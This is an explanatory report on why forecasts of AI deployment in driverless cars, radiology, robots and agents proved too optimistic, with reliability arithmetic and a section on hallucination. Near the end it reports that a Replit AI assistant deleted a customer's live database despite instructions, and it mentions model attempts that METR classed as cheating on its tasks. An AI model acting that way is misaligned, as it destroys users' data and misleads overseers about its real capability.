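The belief that people expect too much of AI in practical use comes mainly from a few famous predictions, not from forecasting tournaments. Company heads and scientists predicted that by a certain year AI would drive taxis, replace radiologists, do housework or take office jobs, and most of those years passed without it happening. Predictions of this kind can hardly err by putting an advance too late, so the number that failed is weak evidence of bias, and the reasons they failed are more informative.

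Three errors can make a forecast of deployment too optimistic. A forecaster makes a capability error by expecting deployment when nobody can yet build a system that does the task under normal conditions. In a reliability error, the system can do the task but fails too often to work without close supervision. In an adoption error, a good enough system exists, but laws, costs or habits delay its use. A failed forecast can involve more than one of these errors, and they can be hard to tell apart. For example, if a regulator bans a car because it keeps making dangerous mistakes, the delay looks like an adoption error but is caused by poor reliability.

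### Driverless cars: the early deadlines

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, began offering rides to selected residents of Phoenix in April 2017. Brin's forecast came true in a very limited way, since few people could sign up and a Waymo employee sat behind the wheel. In 2016 Ford said that by 2021 it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride-hailing services, but it produced none.

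In April 2019, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, was "very confident" that the company would have robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, in 2020, and expected more than a million of them that year, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. They would be customers' cars, which the owners could send out to pick up passengers. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) reports Musk's one caveat, that regulators would not have approved the cars everywhere. Musk also expected Tesla to be selling cars with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021, as Allan (2019) reported in *Elon Musk plans robotaxis from Tesla by 2020*.

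Tesla had no robotaxis at the end of 2020. Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public that October, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and it rarely rains.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has graded forecasts about driverless cars every year since 2018. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen of them had deadlines up to and including 2025, and none of the 18 had come true by the start of 2026, even late. Brooks grades strictly and doesn't call a service driverless if remote staff help the cars out of difficult situations. A more lenient grader might have counted a few of these forecasts as late rather than failed.

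Several companies gave up. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit, and Brooks reports that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

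The forecasts for 2020 and 2021 were mainly capability errors. Waymo's cars could manage quiet suburbs, but no company could yet run a driverless taxi service in a busy city, and Musk had promised far more than that. Tesla had permission to operate when it began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in 2025, but it started with only about 30 cars and kept an employee in the front passenger seat of each, so regulation doesn't explain Musk's miss. The error about Cruise is better described as a reliability error. Its cars could drive through San Francisco, but Cruise admitted that people had to intervene a few percent of the time.

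### Waymo's growth and its limits

Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that it reached 500,000 a week in March 2026. Fifteen US cities had a Waymo service in late October 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

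Waymo's main US rival, Amazon's Zoox, is much smaller. In mid-2026 it served parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco and was still not fully open to the public. Even Waymo's fleet is far smaller than the million cars Musk had expected six years earlier. Safety recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 Waymo cars, less than half a percent of that number.

The safety record is much better than the early failures would suggest. Waymo's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. It found 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower. Waymo has an interest in the result, but outside reviewers have checked earlier versions of the research, and the company has to report its crashes to federal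 authorities. A more important limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Freeways have been harder. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from all freeways in the state starting on 11 November, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city it serves but continued its service on ordinary streets.

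The ban is a legal obstacle, but it counts as a reliability error because the state imposed it after repeated mistakes and will lift it once Waymo shows that its cars can handle such situations. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had exposed a similar weakness. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

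How driverless the service is depends on how often people step in. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that remote staff were believed to help every few miles. Figures from California's regulator suggest much less help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The regulator's count might leave out help that cars receive while moving, so the two figures may not be comparable.

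Costs and gaps in regulation have also slowed growth. In the third quarter of 2026, the division of Alphabet (Google's parent company) that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, though some of that loss came from other businesses. Waymo must also pay remote staff, cleaners and workers who free stuck cars, and in California its cars drove 47.9% of their miles that quarter without a passenger. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) adds that expansion is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Forecasters who overlooked these obstacles made errors about adoption, and such errors matter more now that the cars can do most of the driving.

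### Whether recent driverless forecasts are too low

After so many failed predictions, forecasters might have become too cautious. The recent record is mixed.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks: no driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | January 2018 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
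| eWeek: Waymo could reach 1 million weekly rides by early 2026 | 2025 | About 400,000 in February 2026 |
| Musk: 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | October 2025 | Musk cut the plan to about 60 in November |
| Waymo: 1 million weekly rides by the end of 2026 | December 2025 | "More than half a million" in mid-November 2026 |
| Brooks: Waymo will probably reach 10 US cities in 2026 | January 2026 | 15 by late October |
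| Waymo: more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including some abroad | February 2026 | About nine more in the US by late October |

Brooks, the sceptic, underestimated progress in both of his forecasts in the table. He disputes this for the older one, because the San Francisco service relies on remote staff and doesn't always stop where the passenger wants. Most of his 2018 forecasts also gave a "no earlier than" date, which can be wrong only if the advance comes sooner, the opposite of an executive's deadline. His forecast of ten cities was a more ordinary prediction, and Waymo reached that number by March.

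The forecasts of ride numbers were too high. eWeek extended the trend of the previous two years, when rides had doubled about every five months, but the next doubling took 11 months. Waymo set its own target in its *2025 year in review* (2025), and its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, repeated it in February. The forecasting company FutureSearch now thinks Waymo is very unlikely to meet the target. FutureSearch's median forecast for the next figure Waymo reports, early in 2027, is 650,000 rides a week, with a 10% chance of more than 880,000.

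Waymo will therefore probably miss its target by a third or more, which is still a far smaller error than those of 2019. It set the target before the freeway suspensions of 2026, which it could not have foreseen in detail, but the suspensions can't explain all of the gap. FutureSearch estimates that the true figure in late November was between 550,000 and 700,000, which would mean that rides had grown by about 65% to 90% a year since April 2025.

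The expert panel's forecast that driverless cars will make 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 requires their share to double every year. Waymo is growing slightly more slowly than that nationally, and its rides in California, where it gives most of them, rose 50% in the year to September 2026. The forecast looks too high, though new competitors or an end to the freeway ban could change that.

Brooks also expects that fewer than 50 of the largest US cities will have a driverless taxi service before 2028. At the start of 2026, he reasoned that to reach 50, Waymo would have to double the number of cities it serves in 2026 and then increase that number fivefold in 2027. With 15 cities, it would now need to slightly more than triple the number. That is still unlikely, but less so than when he made the calculation.

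### Radiology

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger grades his forecast, which had a five-year deadline, as missed. The number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and a 2025 study still found a significant shortage. Researchers at the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute expect the number of radiologists to grow by another 25.7% by 2055.

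The number of radiologists is a weaker test of Hinton's forecast than it seems, because a new doctor in the United States needs at least five more years of training to become one. Most of those who entered the profession by 2021 had started training before he spoke, so the number would hardly have fallen by the deadline even if every hospital had followed his advice immediately. The shortage is better evidence because it shows that hospitals wanted more radiologists than they could find. The rise in pay also suggests strong demand. The average radiologist earned nearly 50% more in 2025 than in 2015, before adjusting for inflation.

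By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised hundreds of AI tools for radiology, more than for any other medical specialty. Most of them look for particular problems, such as a bleed in the brain or a broken bone, and assist radiologists rather than replace them. Hinton's forecast overestimated AI's ability to do the whole job, because no tool in 2021 could read every kind of scan that a radiologist reads.

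Forecasts of automated radiology also misjudged adoption. A hospital that wants to let software read scans alone needs a regulator to approve it, an insurer to pay for it and someone to take responsibility for missed tumours. The evidence here is not enough to determine how much each obstacle mattered, and the number of authorised tools doesn't measure how much doctors use them. Rising numbers of radiologists don't prove that AI had no effect on their work, because demand for scans can grow faster than software reduces the time each one takes.

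### Household and factory robots

Fewer deadlines have passed for humanoid robots, but the early results are poor. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would probably build several thousand Optimus humanoids that year and that they would be doing useful work by the end of it. A year later he said Optimus was still in research and development and not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

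Other companies had similar trouble. Brooks cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which makers of humanoid robots called the machines overhyped and said most were not yet useful in industry or at home. One maker's technology chief said the hard part was getting a humanoid to do useful work.

The head of another humanoid company predicted that the robots would be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. That deadline has not yet passed. For comparison, a company that Brooks co-founded took more than 20 years to sell 55 million cleaning robots worldwide, and a robot vacuum cleaner is far simpler and cheaper than a humanoid.

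Brooks has an interest in this dispute, because his current company makes warehouse robots that are not humanoid. But he has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories between 2012 and 2018. At the start of 2026, he wrote that humanoid makers showed videos of robots handling objects by themselves, but that someone controlled the robots remotely whenever the companies demonstrated this in person. Their plans for robots in customers' homes also relied on remote operators. He added that the robots could not get up after a fall, that their batteries lasted minutes rather than hours, and that they were not safe to stand near while they walked.

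In 2018 Brooks made several household forecasts that many people considered pessimistic:

- A laboratory would demonstrate a robot that can get around almost any US home no earlier than 2026, and an expensive product would follow no earlier than 2030.
- A robot that carries a parcel from a van to just inside the front door would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2025 and in regular use no earlier than 2028.
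- A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028.

In mid-2026, Brooks reviewed his robot predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and found that even he had been too hopeful. No laboratory had shown a robot that could cope with the clutter and narrow gaps of a real home, and the homes in company videos were film sets with wide, clear paths. Nobody had plausibly demonstrated the parcel robot either, although a carmaker and a robot company had made a film of one in 2019. He knew of no robot that could repeatedly do even one of the elderly-care tasks.

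These are more clearly capability errors than the ones about driverless cars, because the robots have not yet been shown to work under ordinary conditions. Reliability would become the main problem only after that. The design of humanoids also creates a legal obstacle. Safety standards require industrial robots to have a button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid that loses power while balancing may fall on someone. Changing the rule would not remove that danger, so this is not purely an adoption error.

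### AI workers

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, for example by searching files, writing code and running it. AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast as missed, along with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.

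The site had settled five forecasts by September 2026. Only one was correct, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four wrong ones were those of Altman, Amodei and Hinton, and Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct forecast about a mathematics contest and the wrong ones about jobs fit the asymmetry, but the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing public predictions, so its five cases are not a fair sample.

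Altman's forecast is harder to grade than Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis because he said only that agents "may" join the workforce, without saying how many or how large their effect would be. If one company using an agent to write software is enough, the forecast came true in 2025. In the AI 2027 scenario's account, which its authors judge mostly correct, agents had joined one profession, programming, but had not yet had much effect on companies in general.

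The evidence for Altman's forecast was stronger by 2026. In May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Customers also probably wouldn't have paid OpenAI and Anthropic so much for systems that did no useful work, although revenue doesn't separate the work agents did from the work people did with chatbots. If Altman had named 2026 instead of 2025, his forecast would be much harder to call a miss, at least for software.

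The forecasters' main error in 2025 was to overestimate how reliable agents would be. Agents could already do many office and programming tasks, but someone had to check the results, and even the 2026 model failed one in five of the three-hour tasks. The difficulty of adopting agents also contributed to the error, because a company has to give an agent access to its files, decide who answers for mistakes and change how its staff work. Agents were easier to adopt in software because programmers can test an agent's code and undo a bad change, whereas a robotaxi that enters a construction zone can injure someone before anyone can intervene.

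## Reliability requirements and rare cases

People had to intervene too often for Cruise's cars or the AI agents of 2025 to work alone, so someone who saw them only when they worked well could easily have expected too much of them.

This error usually starts with a demonstration or a high benchmark score. A benchmark score is an average over many attempts, but a practical use has a maximum acceptable failure rate. If users will accept one failure in 1,000, a system that succeeds 90% of the time must eliminate 99% of its failures, even though its score will rise by less than ten points. A forecaster who judges by the score sees only that small gap and concludes that the system is almost ready.

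Even a perfect demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails on 14% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row, so 20 successes rule out only failure rates above roughly 14%, at 95% confidence. The company giving the demonstration may also have chosen the tasks.

The acceptable failure rate varies widely between tasks. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives much stricter examples from engineering. One industrial safety standard requires a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000, and US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

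### How failures add up over a long task

If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the job 0.99^20, or 82%, of the time. With 100 steps, it succeeds 37% of the time. To complete the 20-step job 99% of the time, the agent has to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, which is a twentieth of the original error rate. This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that any single error ruins the job. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better.

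The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. He measured a task's length by how long it takes a person, and assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that length. The chance of success on a task of length t is then S(t) = 2^(−t/T50), where T50 is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a T50 of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

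Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate. The last column of the table shows Ord's estimates of how long agents take to go from succeeding at tasks of a given length half the time to succeeding at the higher rate, if horizons double every seven months.

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of T50 | Horizon if T50 is one hour | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes | About 1 year |
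| 90% | 0.15 | 9 minutes | About 2 years |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/70) | 52 seconds | About 4 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 (about 1/700) | 5 seconds | About 6 years |

On these assumptions, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would take about four years to become 99% reliable at them, so someone who expected this in one year would be about three years too early. The delay depends on the pace of progress. METR reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper of March 2025, doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, the delay would be less than two years.

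### Measured horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measured a wider gap between the two horizons than Ord's model predicts. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a set of online notes on METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
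| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | Probably 16 hours or more | 3 hours 6 minutes | Probably 0.19 or less |

The Mythos ratio is uncertain because METR's tasks are too short for such a capable model. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Mythos on the same day as a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those.

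Other long horizons from 2026 are just as uncertain. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. However, the 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. eWEEK (2026) reports a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

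The ratios also depend on METR's method. METR fits one S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to all of a model's results, so it does not measure the 80% horizon separately. Better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon by flattening the whole curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. The 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 both fall in that range, where requiring a slightly higher success rate can shorten the horizon a lot.

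Horizons at 99% are even more sensitive to the choice of curve. Ord's model implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes for GPT-5, while extending METR's curve gives about half a minute. METR publishes no figure at this level, which would require about 300 very different tasks of each approximate length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. METR expects horizons at high success rates to keep growing about as fast as the others, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate.

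Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In 2026 he concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). For a given 50% horizon, a declining rate makes agents less dependable on short tasks than a constant rate would, because more of their failures come early. Zhao cites fitted curves of this kind for the best models that imply 99% horizons between about 1/110 and 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, instead of the 1/70 implied by a constant rate.

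Zhao argues that METR's curves can't show whether the failure rate changes during a task, because the same pattern appears when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a T50 of ten hours for the agent, and half are hard, with a T50 of 30 minutes. The agent then completes 59% of one-hour tasks. If one constant failure rate applied to all tasks, it would complete 35% of two-hour tasks. It instead completes 47%, even though its failure rate is constant within each group. Repeated attempts at the same task suggest that tasks do differ greatly in difficulty. In METR's data, all attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

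### Rare situations

Failures become harder to remove as they become rarer. In a million miles of testing, engineers will have 100 failures to study if their cars fail once every 10,000 miles, but only one if they fail once every million. The remaining failures also have less in common.

Suppose a car fails in ten fairly common situations, each occurring once every 100,000 miles, and in 1,000 rare ones, each occurring once every 10 million miles. Each group causes one failure per 10,000 miles. In a million miles, each common situation will come up about ten times, and fixing all ten will halve the failure rate. But about 900 of the rare situations won't come up at all, and fixing any one of them will remove only 0.05% of the original failures. A fleet would have to drive 100 million miles to meet each rare situation about ten times. These rare situations are called the long tail, and a short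 demonstration route will almost never include them.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software for five years, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and in his experience each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines while he was there. The same amount of work therefore adds 9 points to the success rate, then 0.9, then 0.09, so someone watching only the success rate would think progress had almost stopped.

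If each additional nine of reliability needs ten times as much data as the last, the work per nine can stay constant only if data becomes easier to collect, for example because more cars are on the road or engineers recreate rare situations in simulation. One improvement can also fix many rare failures if they share a cause, such as poor vision at night.

Proving that failures are rare also takes a long time. In 2016, two researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

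If F is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving N miles without a death is (1 − F)^N, which for small F is very close to e^(−FN). To be 95% confident that a car is safer than a human driver, testers need it to drive so far without a death that a car with the human death rate would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−FN) to 0.05 gives FN = ln 20, or about 3.0. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, N is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

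The required distance is 275 million miles only if there are no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million. Even a car twice as safe as a human driver would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the size of an improvement takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement, but objects that the calculation used a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

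Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving alone before putting them on sale. Anyone who forecast in 2016 that driverless cars would be everywhere by 2021 was therefore assuming either that regulators would accept other evidence or that the cars would gather most of their miles while already carrying passengers, as Waymo's did.

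Injuries provide evidence much sooner. RAND puts the 2015 rate for human drivers at 78 injuries per 100 million miles, so less than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough for the same test. But a system that avoids common minor crashes could still kill people by mishandling a rare situation.

### Failure rates of agents and robots in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding and combining information from the web, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the software tools fail.

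The researchers found that reliability had improved only slightly in two years, even though accuracy had risen a lot. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks. Models that could do a task often failed to do it every time, and some did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The models had become better at judging how often they would be right overall, but on the assistant tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent working unattended can't ask for help at the right moment if it can't tell when it has failed.

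These results don't mean that failures were as common in 2026 as in 2024. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy, so a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. If a model improves from no successes in five attempts to four in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, even though it has become far more useful.

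The best 80% horizon measured by METR rose from 25 minutes with GPT-5 to more than three hours with Mythos nine months later. This implies that the failure rate on 25-minute tasks fell from 20% to about 3% or 4%, depending on the curve used. That is a large improvement, but not enough for a task that needs 99% reliability. The newest models also struggle with some ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

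Robots are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that the robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial ran or how fast the line moved.

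Those details determine how often the robot would fail in a factory at a 96% success rate. Suppose it handles one bracket a minute for an eight-hour shift and the 96% applies to each bracket. It would then fail about 19 times in 480 attempts, or once every 25 minutes. At 99% it would fail about five times a shift, and at 99.9% about once every two shifts. If the 96% instead applies to whole containers of ten brackets, the robot would fail on about two containers a shift.

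The number of attempts also matters, because if the robot succeeded in 24 of 25, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99.9%. The trial shows that a humanoid can do useful factory work under real conditions, which humanoids had mostly not done a year earlier. It can't show how many people the factory would need on hand to correct the robot.

### Why some uses tolerate frequent failures

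A high failure rate is acceptable when people can check the work quickly. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, checking an agent's attempt takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes the failed attempts, delegating takes an average of c + (1 − p)T minutes of human time, so it saves time whenever p is greater than c/T. For a one-hour task with a ten-minute check, that means any success rate above 17%.

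When an agent's work isn't checked, the acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure does. If an undetected failure does damage worth 100 hours of work, an agent that saves one hour per task has to fail less than 1% of the time to be worth using. The same agent can therefore be far more reliable than one customer needs and not nearly reliable enough for another.

Programmers adopted AI quickly partly because they can easily check an agent's code. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide use of coding assistants to this kind of human review, and contrast them with customer-service chatbots, whose answers reach the customer directly. Differences in how well uses tolerate mistakes may also explain why forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue but expected too much of driverless cars. Revenue could grow through the more tolerant uses long before AI was dependable enough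 for uses like driving.

Retries can also lower the threshold, but they help less when an agent fails the same tasks every time. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. But on tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, three attempts would raise its success rate from 50% to only about 63%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 67%. Retries also require a way to recognise which attempt worked.

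Human backup has limits too. METR warns that halving how often people have to step in may not halve their work, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated. Many failures can also happen at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco produced more requests than Waymo's remote staff could answer.

The acceptable failure rate is also partly a political choice. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that driverless cars would improve faster in wide use because they would learn from more miles. A government that accepted cars slightly safer than human drivers could have them years before one that insisted on near perfection, so forecasting deployment partly means forecasting what regulators and the public will accept.

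Some coding tasks also leave little room for error. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, despite instructions not to, before anyone could review the action.

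## Forecasts that hallucination would be eliminated

Language models can do harm by hallucinating, which means presenting a false statement as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions an early case in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for citing court cases that a model had invented. In 2023, several heads of AI companies predicted that hallucination would soon be mostly solved.

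### What people predicted

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against it. Crovitz writes in *AI gets accurate* that Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. That is a much weaker forecast than the public one, and it doesn't specify what the 20% is a share of.

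Sam Altman made a similar prediction in New Delhi that month. *Tech experts are starting to doubt* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that he thought OpenAI would get the problem to a "much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. That put his deadline between December 2024 and June 2025.

Crovitz, whose company NewsGuard licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft, expected models to begin to stop making things up in 2024. A former Google researcher made the forecast in the title of Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expected training with human feedback to remove hallucinations eventually but set no date, according to Turing Post.

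Others thought hallucination was inherent to the models. "This isn't fixable," the linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien. She added that if models improved, the remaining errors would probably be about more obscure things, where readers are less likely to notice them.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a language model is more likely to go wrong the longer its answer, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. *Objective-Driven AI*, Demin's notes on LeCun's July 2023 talk, records the conclusion that such models can't be made factual. In posts reproduced on Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training could make e smaller but said that it could not eliminate the problem.

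The argument assumes that a model can never recover from a wrong token, and later models show that either this assumption is false or e is tiny. If e were one in 1,000, a 27,000-token answer would be correct about twice in a trillion attempts. GPT-6 Astra averages that many tokens per task in the main set of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), and it gets many of the tasks right. Longer answers can even be more accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

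### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It rarely makes mistakes on things that follow patterns, such as spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it in that text. Albert Einstein's appears in many documents, but an ordinary person's may appear in a single obituary or nowhere.

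The paper's main result is that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting a list of half true and half false statements. If the model can't tell a person's right birthday from the 364 wrong ones, it has to guess when sorting and gets about half the list wrong. The bound then implies that nearly all the birthdays it writes will be false, as one would expect from picking dates at random.

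For facts of this kind, the expected error rate depends on how many appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This relies on Alan Turing's idea for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 birds someone has seen were each the only one of its species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, many facts that appear once suggest that many others don't appear at all.

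The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors, and it doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time. But it applies only to a model whose probabilities match the text it learned from, which is what the first stage of training aims for. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only in models that have had just the first stage of training.

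The second stage could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way, and the other could give partial credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and a right answer scores one point. If wrong answers and declining both score 0, guessing averages 0.3 points, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points, so declining is better. Whether the model should guess depends on the size of the penalty, as the table shows.

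| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score from guessing at 30% confidence | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | 0% |
| 0.25 points | +0.125 | 20% |
| 1 point | −0.40 | 50% |
| 9 points | −6.00 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. They prove that guessing gives the best score on an ordinary test, but they don't show how much of the hallucination in real models comes from developers pursuing such scores.

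### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers to difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, whether it answered wrongly, answered partly right or declined.

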